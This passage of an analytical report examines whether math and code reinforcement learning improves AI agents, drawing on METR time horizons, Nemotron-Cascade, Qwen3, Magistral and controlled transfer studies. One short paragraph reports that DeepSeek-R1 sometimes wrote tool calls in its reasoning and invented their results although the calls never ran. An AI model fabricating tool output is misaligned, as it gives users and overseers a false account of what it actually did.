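|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 | 4–18 | 1.7 |
| o1-preview | 22 | 11–40 | 4.6 |
| o1 | 39 | 18–82 | 6.0 |
| o3 | 92 | 46–169 | 20.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18 | 9–35 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27 | 14–51 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 31 | 13–64 | 3.8 |
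| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 29 | 13–58 | 4.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54 | 28–89 | 15.2 |

The intervals are wide, and many overlap. Much of the uncertainty probably comes from the choice of tasks. Because the tasks were largely the same for every model, the ranking is likely more reliable than the individual numbers.

The comparison between GPT-4o and o1-preview is the best evidence from this generation that reasoning training helps agents. OpenAI hadn't trained o1-preview to run code or edit files, yet its horizon was about 2.4 times as long as GPT-4o's on tasks that require that kind of work. The comparison's main weakness is that METR ran the two models in different scaffolds, each chosen to suit the model. It also doesn't cover rival models. When METR first tested o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024, neither outperformed the best public model it had already evaluated.

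METR ran V3 and R1 in nearly the same scaffold, in which the model writes a plan, proposes six commands and rates them, and the scaffold runs the highest-rated one. With the pretrained model and scaffold roughly constant, R1's horizon was about 1.5 times V3's at the 50% level, but only about 1.1 times at the 80% level. METR's earlier *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025), which used a different set of tasks, found an even smaller difference, with R1 at slightly over 35 minutes and V3 at slightly under 33. METR called it surprising that so much extra reasoning had made so little difference, given the much larger gap between GPT-4o and o1-preview.

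On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning research tasks, R1 again performed about as well as V3. R1 needed a 16-hour budget to match what o1 achieved with a one-hour budget.

METR also read R1's runs and found problems that math training probably would not fix. R1 sometimes wrote a tool call in its chain of thought and made up the result, though the call never ran. When told to make exactly one call, it sometimes made none or several. It also recovered poorly from mistakes, repeatedly failing to debug its own code when starting over might have worked better. R1 had no built-in function calling, so METR had it write commands in marked blocks of text and executed the first one. METR speculated that some basic agent training could improve the model significantly.

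R1-0528 added built-in function calling, but its horizon was only four minutes longer than the original R1's, and its 80% horizon was slightly shorter. Both differences are well within the noise. This is a weak result compared with its gains of 17.5 points on AIME 2025 and 8.4 on agentless software repair. But METR may have underestimated the DeepSeek models, because it spent only about one working day adapting its setup to each. In the earlier evaluation, less than a week of adjustments had noticeably improved R1's results on practice tasks. According to METR's *Evaluation reports*, it also tested the DeepSeek models without DeepSeek's involvement, whereas it worked with OpenAI on o1-preview and o3.

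The gains were larger for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon was almost twice as long as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, and its 80% horizon was more than three times as long. Its 80% horizon was also about two and a half times as long as o1's, a larger advantage than it had at the 50% level. Compared with o1, o3 had a horizon more than twice as long at the 50% level and more than three times as long at the 80% level. This fits the idea that training for practical tasks and tools makes an agent more reliable, but a better underlying model could produce the same pattern.

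These tasks are also tidier than most real work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that they are self-contained and that a program can score them automatically. METR also warned there in May 2026 that its tasks could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which suggests how far agents have advanced since o3, whose horizon was an hour and a half.

### Too many changes at once

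None of these comparisons isolates the effect of reasoning training, because the base model, data, scaffold and tool training often changed too. Between o1 and o3, OpenAI increased the amount of RL, trained the model to use tools and let it think for longer. Anthropic shifted its training towards business tasks and added a thinking mode in the same release. DeepSeek used the same pretrained model for V3 and R1, but changed both the SFT data and the RL, and R1 wrote far more before it answered.

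Different ways of measuring add to the problem. OpenAI ran o3 on 477 SWE-bench issues and Anthropic ran Claude on 489, leaving out issues that didn't work on their computers. GPT-4o scores 38.8% in DeepSeek's comparison and about six points lower in OpenAI's, a gap not much smaller than the improvement from GPT-4o to o1-preview. Scores on τ-bench also depend on which model plays the customer. OpenAI switched from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 for some runs because GPT-4.1 followed the role's instructions much better.

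Even perfect measurements might not give a single answer, because the benefit of better reasoning can depend on how well the agent uses tools, and vice versa. Suppose an agent plans well on 60% of tasks and uses its tools correctly on 50%. If the two are independent and success requires both, it completes 30% of tasks. Reasoning training that raises the planning figure to 90% would bring this to 45%, while tool training that raises the tool-use figure to 90% would bring it to 54%. With both kinds of training, the agent would complete 81%. That is a gain of 51 percentage points, 12 more than the sum of the separate gains of 15 and 24.

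R1 may have been an agent of this kind, one that reasoned well but couldn't fully use its reasoning because it handled tools badly. In that case, the results from V3 and R1 would understate the value of math and code training, while those from o1 and o3 would overstate it, because tool training arrived at the same time and made the reasoning more useful.

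## How do agent scores change at each stage of an open training run?

In an open training run, the developer publishes the recipe and tests the same model after each stage. Only one kind of training changes between neighbouring scores, which avoids some of the problems with comparing o1 and o3, or DeepSeek-V3 and R1. The most detailed record comes from Nemotron-Cascade, which NVIDIA released in December 2025. RL on math and code accounted for 11% to 30% of its models' improvement in software repair during RL, while RL on software repair itself accounted for 41% to 63%. But those shares come from an agentless pipeline, and another NVIDIA experiment suggests that math and code may have contributed less.

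### Nemotron-Cascade, one stage at a time

Wang and colleagues built three models on pretrained versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. Two of them, 8B-Thinking and 14B-Thinking (with 8 and 14 billion parameters), always reason before they answer. The third, 8B unified, can also answer directly. After SFT, all three went through five stages of RL:

1. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a 72-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences scored each response. The developers kept math and competitive programming out of this stage.
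2. Instruction-following RL rewarded the models for obeying constraints that a program can check, such as a word limit.
3. Math RL compared the models' final answers with known ones.
4. Code RL used about 9,800 competitive-programming problems.
5. Software-engineering RL, or repair RL for short, gave the models a bug report and some files from the project and rewarded patches that resembled the human fix. The developers did not run the patches. They asked the repair model Kimi-Dev whether each patch solved the problem as the human one did, and used the probability of a "yes" as the reward.

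After each stage, they measured the percentage of SWE-bench Verified issues that the models resolved:

| Stage just completed | 8B unified | 8B-Thinking | 14B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.1 | 30.2 | 34.5 |
| RLHF | 28.2 | 33.3 | 38.8 |
| Instruction-following RL | 28.3 | 32.4 | 38.4 |
| Math RL | 30.6 | 32.5 | 39.7 |
| Code RL | 31.6 | 33.3 | 39.6 |
| Repair RL | 37.2 | 38.5 | 43.1 |

To find a stage's share of the gain, divide the change during that stage by the change over all five RL stages:

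share = (score after the stage − score before it) / (final score − score after SFT)

For the 8B unified model, math and code RL together raised the score from 28.3% to 31.6%. That is 3.3 points out of a total gain of 11.1, or about 30%. The same calculation for all three models gives:

| Part of the RL gain | 8B unified | 8B-Thinking | 14B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF and instruction following | 2.2 points (20%) | 2.2 points (27%) | 3.9 points (45%) |
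| Math and code | 3.3 points (30%) | 0.9 points (11%) | 1.2 points (14%) |
| Software repair | 5.6 points (50%) | 5.2 points (63%) | 3.5 points (41%) |
| Total | 11.1 points | 8.3 points | 8.6 points |

In the 8B models, repair RL also produced a much larger gain than math RL from roughly a quarter as many attempts. Repair RL used about 123,000 attempts, while math RL used about 512,000 (500 updates, each with eight attempts at 128 problems).

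The row for RLHF and instruction following is the most surprising. RLHF alone gave the 14B model 4.3 points, more than repair RL did, although RLHF's prompts had nothing to do with programming contests. It also raised all three models by 9 to 11 points on the programming test LiveCodeBench. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the models becoming less repetitive and long-winded. Before RL, small and medium-sized models failed to finish 15% to 20% of their answers to AIME problems within 32,000 tokens. The SWE-bench tests also allowed 32,000 tokens of thinking, so part of the early gain in software repair may come from models finishing their patches.

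During math RL, 8B-Thinking gained 7.9 points on AIME 2025 but only 0.1 on SWE-bench, while the 14B model gained 1.0 on AIME and 1.3 on SWE-bench. If math practice directly improved software repair, one might expect the model with the larger math gain to have the larger repair gain too. Code RL, which resembles software repair more closely, raised scores on the latest version of LiveCodeBench by 2.4 to 4.1 points but never added more than one point on SWE-bench.

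Wang and colleagues' breakdown of the unified model's LiveCodeBench results suggests a possible reason. Math RL helped much more with problems about mathematics, graphs and geometry than with problems about strings and data structures. Ordinary bugs in Python projects are probably more like the string and data structure problems than the geometry ones.

### How reliable are the shares?

Each score in the table averages four runs on 500 issues, or 2,000 attempts. Random variation in those attempts gives each score a standard error of at most about 1.1 points, and the difference between two scores a standard error of about 1.5. All three gains from repair RL are more than twice the standard error of a difference. For math and code together, only the 8B unified model's gain of 3.3 points is that large. Averaged over the three models, math and code added 1.8 points, with a standard error of about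 0.9, so they probably helped a little, but the size of the gain is uncertain. These standard errors don't include variation between training runs, because the developers trained each model through the pipeline only once.

Part of the unified model's gain may have come from catching up with 8B-Thinking, the model that had learned only from examples with a chain of thought. The unified model started RL about four points behind 8B-Thinking and finished 1.3 points behind, and the gap narrowed by about two points during math RL. Some of the effect of math RL on the unified model may therefore have been to strengthen reasoning skills that 8B-Thinking already had.

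A stage's share of the gain also depends on its place in the order. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues ran repair RL on a 14B checkpoint that had not been through math or code RL. With the same limit on prompt length as in the final model's training, its score rose from 38.8% to 42.7%, compared with 43.1% for the full pipeline. Leaving out math and code RL therefore lowered the score by 0.4 points, which is about 5% of the 14B model's total gain rather than 14%. Even 0.4 points may overstate their contribution, because the final model's repair stage used 16 attempts per problem and the experiment used eight. But the difference is much smaller than the likely error, so 5% is no more exact than 14%.

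Math and code RL added 1.2 points to a 14B model that had not yet been trained on repair, but it added little when repair RL followed. This would be expected if the two stages taught some of the same skills, such as following a program's logic without making mistakes. The first result matters more to a developer with no repair data, and the second to one who already plans to run repair RL.

The order of the stages could also have hidden some of the benefit of math RL. Math RL began with a limit of 24,000 tokens per answer, which taught the models to shorten overlong reasoning, but RLHF had already taught them much of this. In an early version of the pipeline, Wang and colleagues put math and code first. With that order, some of the improvement that now appears after RLHF might have appeared after math RL. They switched because RLHF gave math training a better starting point, and they did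 not publish stage-by-stage software scores for the early version.

A larger problem is that the shares cover only the gain from RL. The models already had 70% to 80% of their final scores after SFT, which mixed millions of worked solutions to math and programming problems with 127,000 examples of code repair, 92,000 of finding the right files and 31,000 of writing tests. DeepSeek-R1-0528 wrote the last three sets, which were repeated three times in the second half of SFT. The published scores don't show how much of the 26% to 35% after SFT came from the math and how much from the repair examples. Because the models had already seen repair examples, the run also didn't test whether math RL can improve software repair in a model that has seen none, which would be the hardest test of transfer.

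The scores come from an agentless pipeline, so they measure only a narrow part of an agent's work. The model only partly chose the files, because the pipeline combined its suggestions with rankings from a separate search model, which was better at finding the right ones. The developers calculated the stage-by-stage scores by averaging the success of single patches instead of picking the best of many. The results are therefore good evidence about patch writing, which is the skill that repair RL trained.

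Wang and colleagues did not publish function-calling scores after each stage, but their final results give some reason not to assume that gains in math and code carry over to function calling. Nemotron-Cascade-8B beat Alibaba's finished Qwen3-8B, built on the same pretrained model, by 13.5 points on AIME 2024 and 16.7 on agentless SWE-bench. But it scored 64.4% on version 3 of the function-calling test BFCL, compared with 68.1% for Qwen3-8B. The 14B model trailed its Qwen3 counterpart by 2.9 points on the same test. Nemotron-Cascade's SFT data included tool-use conversations, but none of its RL stages included training on tool calls.

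### Tool use in Qwen3-32B

*Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, covers tool calls more directly. It describes four stages of training after pretraining. The first was SFT on long chains of thought for math, code, logic and science. The second was reasoning RL on 3,995 problems with checkable answers, focused on math and code. The third, called thinking mode fusion, used more SFT to teach the model to answer with or without a chain of thought. The fourth, general RL, covered more than 20 kinds of tasks and included some agentic RL, since in some tasks the model called tools over several turns and received real results.

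The Qwen Team tested the 32-billion-parameter model after each of the last three stages:

| Test and mode | After reasoning RL | After mode fusion | After general RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolUse, thinking | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 |
| ToolUse, non-thinking | – | 73.2 | 86.5 |
| BFCL v3, thinking | 69.0 | 68.4 | 70.3 |
| BFCL v3, non-thinking | – | 61.5 | 63.0 |
| AIME 2024, thinking | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
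| AIME 2024, non-thinking | – | 28.5 | 31.0 |

ToolUse is the team's in-house test of how reliably a model handles tool calls, including conversations that need several. The score depends on whether the model recognises what the user wants, formats the call correctly and fills in the right arguments. The table has no scores from before reasoning RL, so it can't show whether reasoning RL helped with any of this. Over the last two stages, which came after reasoning RL, the ToolUse score in thinking mode rose by 22.2 points, 15.1 of them from general RL, while the AIME score fell by 2.4 points.

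A model that could already solve more than 80% of AIME problems still made many mistakes with tools. It then became much more reliable with them but slightly worse at math. The Qwen Team suspects that training on a wide range of tasks weakened the model's specialised abilities, and accepted that loss in exchange for a more versatile model.

On BFCL, by contrast, the model scored 69.0% straight after reasoning RL and only 70.3% at the end of training. This suggests that a model can nearly reach its final level of function calling before any dedicated practice in post-training, though the pretraining data may have contained plenty of function calls. BFCL also does not seem to require much mathematical ability. In the same report, GPT-4o scored 11.1% on AIME 2024 but 72.5% on BFCL, higher than every Qwen3 model, while some models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did far better than GPT-4o at math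 and far worse on BFCL.

It isn't clear why the two tool tests gave such different results. The team may have designed ToolUse around the same kinds of tasks it used in training, which would make a large gain easy to get and weaker evidence of skill with unfamiliar tools. ToolUse may also depend more on following formats. The model's score on IFEval, which tests whether it follows checkable instructions, rose from 73.0% to 85.0% over the same two stages. Thinking mode fusion raised the ToolUse score by 7.1 points even though the team lists no tool calls among the data it added for direct answers. Better instruction following could account for some of that gain and some of the 15.1 points gained later in general RL. General RL included many other kinds of training, so its whole effect can't be credited to practice with tools.

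Comparing scores with thinking on and off helps separate knowing how to use a tool from reasoning at length about it. In the final model, turning thinking on raised the AIME score by about 50 points and BFCL by 7.3, but lowered ToolUse by one. General RL improved ToolUse by 15.1 points with thinking and 13.3 without, so the model could use what it learned about tools in that stage without a chain of thought. This is more consistent with a skill that consists largely of conventions, such as when to call a function and how to write the request, than with one that depends on long deliberation. But many agent tasks require more planning than single function calls do, and the Qwen Team published no stage-by-stage scores for repairing software or working in a terminal.

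### Function calling before and after math and code RL

Alibaba's table doesn't compare tool use before and after reasoning RL. The French company Mistral made that comparison for its first reasoning model. *Magistral* (2025) explains that Mistral started with Mistral Medium 3 and trained it by RL alone, without first training it on reasoning examples from any other model. The training used only text-based math and programming problems with checkable solutions. Mistral reduced an initial set of about 699,000 math problems to 38,000 by removing those it could not check and those that were too easy or too hard. A response earned 0.1 for following the required format and 0.9 for being correct, with small adjustments for length and for keeping to the user's language.

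Mistral reports a gain of nearly 50% on AIME 2024, while function calling stayed at the same level or improved. Because the training included no tool calls, this is a cleaner test of transfer than anything in the Nemotron-Cascade or Qwen3 records. The result suggests that the training did not harm function calling. It is much weaker evidence that the training improves agents, because function calling may only have stayed level and is a small part of what an agent does.

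Mistral also removed GRPO's KL penalty on drifting from the starting model, so the penalty can't be the reason that function calling survived. Wang and colleagues, who removed it too, suggest several reasons why RL tends to preserve old skills. The model learns from its own responses, so it keeps producing its old behaviour wherever that behaviour still earns rewards. SFT trains the model on text it didn't write, which has no examples of the old skill unless the developer adds them. Rewards in different areas also tend to be compatible, since accuracy is useful in all of them. Wang and colleagues expect more forgetting where rewards conflict, for example if one stage favours short answers and another favours detailed ones.

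DeepSeek-R1's poor function calling may have come from its single-turn SFT examples rather than from RL. Mistral's result makes this a little more likely, because Magistral Medium kept its ability to call functions after RL on similar subjects without that kind of SFT. But the comparison is only suggestive, because the companies started from different models, and DeepSeek's began RL without the earlier training that Mistral Medium 3 had received.

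### From an agentless pipeline to a real agent

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, March 2026) provides more direct evidence on whether better patch writing helps an agent that chooses its own steps. The model has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. The paper reports tests before and after a stage of repair RL in which the model never acted as an agent. As in the first Nemotron-Cascade, it saw a bug report and some files and wrote a patch in one turn. The tests used both an agentless pipeline and OpenHands, a scaffold that lets the model search the project, edit files and run tests over up to 200 turns.

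| SWE-bench Verified | Before agentless repair RL | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agentless pipeline, average of four runs | 41.9% | 44.3% |
| Agentless pipeline, solved at least once in four runs | 55.2% | 57.4% |
| OpenHands, average of four runs | 49.8% | 50.8% |
| OpenHands, solved at least once in four runs | 64.2% | 65.0% |

Yang, Liu and colleagues conclude that improving a model's patches can help it in other scaffolds. The results point that way, but the one-point gain is smaller than its likely error of up to 1.6 points. If the averages are accurate, a little over 40% of the improvement carried over to the agent. The training used the same kind of bug and the same programming language, so gains from training on math or contest problems would probably carry over less.

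An experiment with SFT also found a small gain. When the developers fine-tuned a model only on records of agents repairing software, it resolved 48.9% of the issues when run in OpenHands. Adding agentless repair examples raised this to 49.9%. The share of issues solved at least once in four runs rose more, from 62.8% to 65.2%. The second model had more training data as well as different data. Still, two separate experiments found a gain of about one point, which makes a small real effect more believable than either result does alone.

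The way the model was trained and tested in OpenHands may have limited the transfer. In SFT, it learned to think before writing a patch in the agentless pipeline but to act without thinking in OpenHands, and the developers also turned thinking off for the OpenHands tests. Better reasoning could therefore help the agent only through changes to the model's parameters, not through longer thinking before each step.

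Later training did not add much either. The finished model scored 50.2% in OpenHands, after a further stage that trained it there with real tests as the reward. In the developers' preliminary experiment, SFT alone had reached 49.9%. That checkpoint may differ from the one they took into RL, so the comparison is rough. Even so, the RL stages as a whole, including one on very hard programming problems, seem to have left the model's multi-turn repair score about where SFT had put it. This suggests that most of the model's ability to repair software as an agent came from imitating other agents during SFT.

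Nemotron-Cascade 2 had no separate math RL stage, so it can't isolate the effect of math RL. Its developers got strong math results from SFT on about 4.4 million examples of competition problems and more than 800,000 examples of writing and checking proofs. Some later RL stages shortened the model's reasoning, which risked weakening its math. To recover lost performance, the developers distilled the model on the token probabilities of its own earlier checkpoints, using the one saved right after SFT as the math teacher.

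### Gold medals and weaker agents

The result was a model with remarkable contest scores for its size. It reached the gold-medal standard on the 2025 problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, with 35 points out of 42, and of the International Olympiad in Informatics. It also solved 10 of the 12 problems from that year's ICPC World Finals, the leading programming contest for university teams. As an agent, it was well behind Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model of similar size. The table also includes NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, which shares a pretrained model with Nemotron-Cascade 2:

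| Test | Nemotron 3 Nano | Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, without tools | 89.1 | 92.4 | 91.9 |
| LiveCodeBench v6, without tools | 68.3 | 87.2 | 74.6 |
| BFCL v4 | 53.8 | 52.9 | 67.3 |
| τ²-bench | 49.0 | 58.9 | 81.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 8.5 | 21.1 | 40.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.8 | 50.2 | 69.2 |

The gold medals exaggerate the contrast between the model's contest and agent results. For the mathematical olympiad, the model wrote many proofs, checked them and refined the best over several rounds. For the university contest, it generated up to 1,000 solutions per problem. The agent scores, however, are average success rates for a single run. Without the extra search, Nemotron-Cascade 2 and Qwen3.5 were nearly level on AIME 2025. LiveCodeBench is better evidence of the contrast. Nemotron-Cascade 2 led Qwen3.5 by 12.6 points there, but its success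 rate on software issues was 19 points lower and it completed about half as many terminal tasks.

Yang, Liu and colleagues attribute the weaker agent results and lower scores on knowledge tests to insufficient pretraining on knowledge and insufficient agentic RL. Both explanations are plausible. Qwen3.5 scored 84.2% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 76.1% for Nemotron-Cascade 2. An agent that knows more about software packages and operating systems should need fewer steps to configure a server. The RL recipe also included few agent tasks outside software. Tool calling made up about 30% of one stage that lasted only 70 updates. But the developers didn't test the two causes separately, and they could not have matched Qwen3.5's pretraining.

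Nemotron-Cascade 2 starts from the same pretrained model as Nemotron 3 Nano, so the differences in their scores come from post-training. With the new post-training, the LiveCodeBench score rose by almost 19 points and the Terminal-Bench score more than doubled. The Terminal-Bench gain may not come from contest skill, because Nemotron-Cascade 2 also added 490,000 terminal examples to SFT. Of these, 162,000 were math problems turned into terminal tasks, which the model learned to solve by running commands and reading the output. For conversations with several tools, Nemotron-Cascade 2 reused 822,000 examples from Nano's training, and the results were mixed. The τ²-bench score rose by 9.9 points, while the BFCL score fell by 0.9.

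Some of the τ²-bench gain may come from how the developers ran the test. They kept the model's reasoning from after the customer's latest message, which raised the score by three to five points over the benchmark's standard procedure of deleting it. In the telephone tasks, they also stated three times in the prompt that the model should guide the customer through the steps. The BFCL result is harder to dismiss. A model that was much better at contest programming, built on the same pretrained model and trained on the same tool conversations, was no better at calling functions.

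## Does training on math alone carry over to agent tasks in controlled experiments?

Open training runs mix math with many other kinds of data, so to isolate its effect, researchers have also trained models on math alone and tested them on other tasks. Most of these experiments use models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Training on written math problems usually improves performance on other written reasoning problems, though by less than the best-known study suggests. Its effect on tool use varies between models. Models trained to solve math problems with a tool also get better at using that tool in other subjects. But hardly any of these experiments include a real agent benchmark.

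### The Transferability Index

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open models to see whether those that had improved at math had improved at anything else. They sorted their tests into math, "other reasoning" (science, medicine, programming and planning) and "non-reasoning" (such as answering questions about a passage or following formatting instructions). For each test they calculated the relative gain, which is the change in score divided by the starting model's score. The Transferability Index compares the average gains of two groups:

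TI = (average relative gain outside math / average relative gain in math) × 100%

A positive index means that performance outside math improved along with math, and a negative one means that it got worse.

All nine SFT models in the audit had a negative index for non-reasoning tests, while five of the six RL models had a positive one. On other reasoning tests, the two groups overlapped. But all six RL models started from base models, which have had only pretraining, while seven of the nine SFT models started from models already tuned to follow instructions. A tuned model has more ability to lose, and a base model can improve a lot just by learning the expected answer format. The audit therefore can't show that RL itself caused the difference.

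Huan and colleagues dealt with this by training one base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, in different ways on the same 47,000 math problems. For RL, they used GRPO and rewarded correct final answers. For SFT, they had the larger Qwen3-32B write solutions and kept the correct ones. One SFT model learned from solutions written with thinking mode on, and another from solutions written with it off. The table shows the base model, the RL model and the first of the SFT models:

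| Test | Base | After RL | Relative gain from RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (math) | 13.0 | 55.7 | +328% | 52.0 |
| AIME 2025 (math) | 9.3 | 38.0 | +309% | 37.0 |
| MATH500 (math) | 60.4 | 87.8 | +45% | 85.0 |
| OlympiadBench (math) | 27.9 | 33.8 | +21% | 25.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | +35% | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | +37% | 21.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | +511% | 68.6 |
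| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 40.2 | +7% | 34.8 |

The RL model's average relative gain is about 176% on the four math tests and 148% on the four others. Read literally, the index means that the relative gain outside math was about 84% (148/176) as large as the gain in math. The paper reports an index of 79.6%, which doesn't quite match its own scores.

ACPBench accounts for about 87% of the RL model's total relative gain on the four non-math tests. The average gain on the other three is 26%. Excluding ACPBench lowers the RL model's index to about 15% and the SFT model's from about 86% to roughly zero.

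The index also exaggerates changes from low starting scores, and both AIME math tests began near 10%. The RL model gained an average of 26 percentage points in math and 9.5 on the three remaining tests. For a model trained only on math, that is still a real improvement, especially the 11-point gain in programming, but it is much more modest than an index of 80% implies.

### A planning test without any acting

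ACPBench is the closest thing to an agent test in the study, and Huan and colleagues describe it as covering "agent planning". Its questions cover classical planning problems, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages, and one might be about which action is possible in a given situation. The model picks an answer without acting in an environment, so it could do very well without ever having made a tool call or recovered from a failed action.

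The base model's score of 10.7% is also suspiciously low. Huan and colleagues used only the multiple-choice questions. In *ACPBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the test, Gemma 7B, an older and smaller model, scored between 22% and 35% on such questions in each of 13 planning domains. Huan and colleagues also report a score of 0.3% for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Random guessing would score far higher, so the scoring program probably could not find an answer in most of that model's responses. Qwen3-14B-Base may have had a milder form of the same problem. If so, much of the 55-point gain came from learning to state an answer clearly, which would also explain why RL and both kinds of SFT all raised the score to between 65% and 70%.

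A later experiment makes this explanation much more likely. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained the same base model on 48,000 problems from the same collection, again with GRPO. In their tests, the base model scored 54.3% on ACPBench, and math RL raised that to 66.1%. The two studies' scores after training are nearly the same, but their scores for the base model differ by more than 40 points. Different prompts or a different selection of questions could easily cause such a gap. On the seven math and other-reasoning tests in both studies, Cheng and colleagues' scores give a Transferability Index of about 18%, compared with about 65% for the original scores.

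A gain of about 12 points on planning questions is still useful, and it suggests that math training can improve planning, at least when the problem fits in a single prompt.

### The same math, different effects

Cheng and colleagues also trained a second model, Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, on the same math problems. The effects outside math were often the opposite:

| Test | Qwen, before | Qwen, after math RL | Gemma, before | Gemma, after math RL |
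|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| ACPBench | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| IFEval (instruction following) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

Qwen improved at planning questions and got worse at tool use, while Gemma did the reverse. The ToolUse test comes from ToolAlpaca, a collection of simulated tool-use cases, and is unrelated to Alibaba's in-house test of the same name. It is probably too small to be conclusive. Every score the paper reports for it matches a whole number of correct answers out of 97, so Qwen's loss would amount to eight questions and Gemma's gain to nine, differences that chance alone could produce. Cheng and colleagues also limited responses on this test to 4,096 tokens, which could penalise a model that had learned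 to think for longer.

Gemma already followed instructions before the training and gained much less in math, so this is not a clean comparison of two model families. Still, the results are a reason not to generalize from one model. An agent that has to obey a company policy needs to be good at following instructions. Instruction following rose by less than a point when Huan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on math, but fell by almost seven points when Cheng and colleagues trained the same model on math.

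Cheng and colleagues offer an explanation of how the same training can help on one task and hurt on another. In their simplified model, the language model first picks a strategy z for a prompt and then carries it out. RL changes which strategies it prefers on the training problems, and the change spreads to new prompts that resemble them. With one training prompt x and one new prompt x′, the rule is

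πₜ(z | x′) ∝ π₀(z | x′) × [πₜ(z | x) / π₀(z | x)]ᶜ

where π₀ and πₜ are the probabilities before and after training, and c measures how much the two prompts have in common. Suppose a model is equally likely to work something out alone or to look it up. Math RL moves it to 90% and 10% on the training problem, which multiplies the odds of working alone by nine. If c is ½ for some new task, the odds there rise by the square root of nine, or three, and the model now works alone 75% of the time. This helps if the task calls for calculation. If the task requires a lookup, the chance that the model chooses the right strategy has fallen from 50% to 25%.

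The evidence for this mechanism is less direct. Cheng and colleagues compared 16 responses to each of 240 questions before and after math RL, using a language model to classify the strategies. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that the base model never used in its responses to the same question, so training did more than remove strategies from a small set. None of the six tests in this analysis involved an agent.

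### Does RL preserve more than SFT?

Huan and colleagues also claim that RL on math leaves a model's other abilities intact, while SFT damages them. On the four non-reasoning tests, their RL model averaged 53%, compared with 46% for the base model and 21% for the model fine-tuned on long reasoning. This matters for agents because many developers fine-tune models on distilled math solutions before RL.

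To look for a cause, the researchers measured how far training had moved each model's internal activations and next-token probabilities. RL changed both less than fine-tuning did. On instruction-following prompts, for example, the KL divergence from the base model was 0.019 for the RL model and 0.283 for the model fine-tuned on solutions written without thinking.

Smaller changes to a model make forgetting less likely, but the measured changes don't fully explain the scores. On non-reasoning tests, the average shift in activations was nearly the same for the RL model (36.9) and the model fine-tuned on long reasoning (38.2), although their scores differed by 32 points. Even if RL changes a model little, that only explains why the model keeps its old skills, not how an agent that already handled tools badly would improve.

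Some of the apparent forgetting may also come from the tests. When Huan and colleagues tested Alibaba's finished Qwen3-14B, it scored 90.5% on IFEval with thinking off and 42.9% with thinking on. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise made-up facts, it scored 70.7% with thinking off and 5.5% with thinking on. The parameters were the same both times, so the model had not forgotten anything. The test setup apparently worked badly with long reasoning. This can't be the whole explanation, because the model fine-tuned on solutions written without thinking scored slightly lower still on both tests. But it is a reason to doubt that SFT on math damages general abilities as much as the scores suggest.

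### Puzzles improve, coding often gets worse

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, ran a similar experiment with programming and logic puzzles as the other subjects. They trained the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 10,000 general math problems, on 10,000 problems from an arithmetic game called CountDown, or on both. They then tested each model on two sets of puzzles and two sets of short programming tasks:

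| Training | Base: puzzles | Base: coding | Tuned: puzzles | Tuned: coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1 | 67.5 | 20.8 | 72.9 |
| General math | 24.1 | 60.6 | 27.3 | 65.8 |
| CountDown | 21.1 | 29.6 | 26.8 | 70.5 |
| Both | 22.4 | 64.2 | 25.8 | 67.4 |

Puzzle scores rose and coding scores fell in every case. The drop in coding scores seems bad for software agents. It also seems to contradict the finding by Huan and colleagues that their RL model got better at programming.

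The averages include opposite changes on the two programming tests. After training on general math, the base model rose from 70% to 82% on HumanEval but fell from 65% to 39% on MBPP. Li and colleagues gave the models three worked examples with each MBPP task and none with HumanEval. A model that had lost its ability to program would probably not have improved by 12 points on HumanEval, so the way it read or answered the MBPP prompts may have caused the drop.

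The puzzle gains need the same caution. On one puzzle test, the base model scored 0.3% before training and 21% after training on general math. But training on code raised its score to 31%, so the original score was probably a poor measure of its ability to solve puzzles. The instruction-tuned model started at 31.5% on the same test, and all three kinds of math training lowered its score slightly. But on the other puzzle test, its score rose from 10% to about 25%, which is better evidence that math training helped with logic.

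Li and colleagues showed that the form of a prompt can strongly affect such results. They trained the instruction-tuned model on puzzles with a template that asks for reasoning and the answer in separate tags. The trained model scored 73.2% on MATH500 with that template, but 1.8% with the standard Qwen template. An agent scaffold differs even more from the format of math training than another template does, so a model could do badly in a scaffold because it hasn't learned the format, even if its reasoning has improved.

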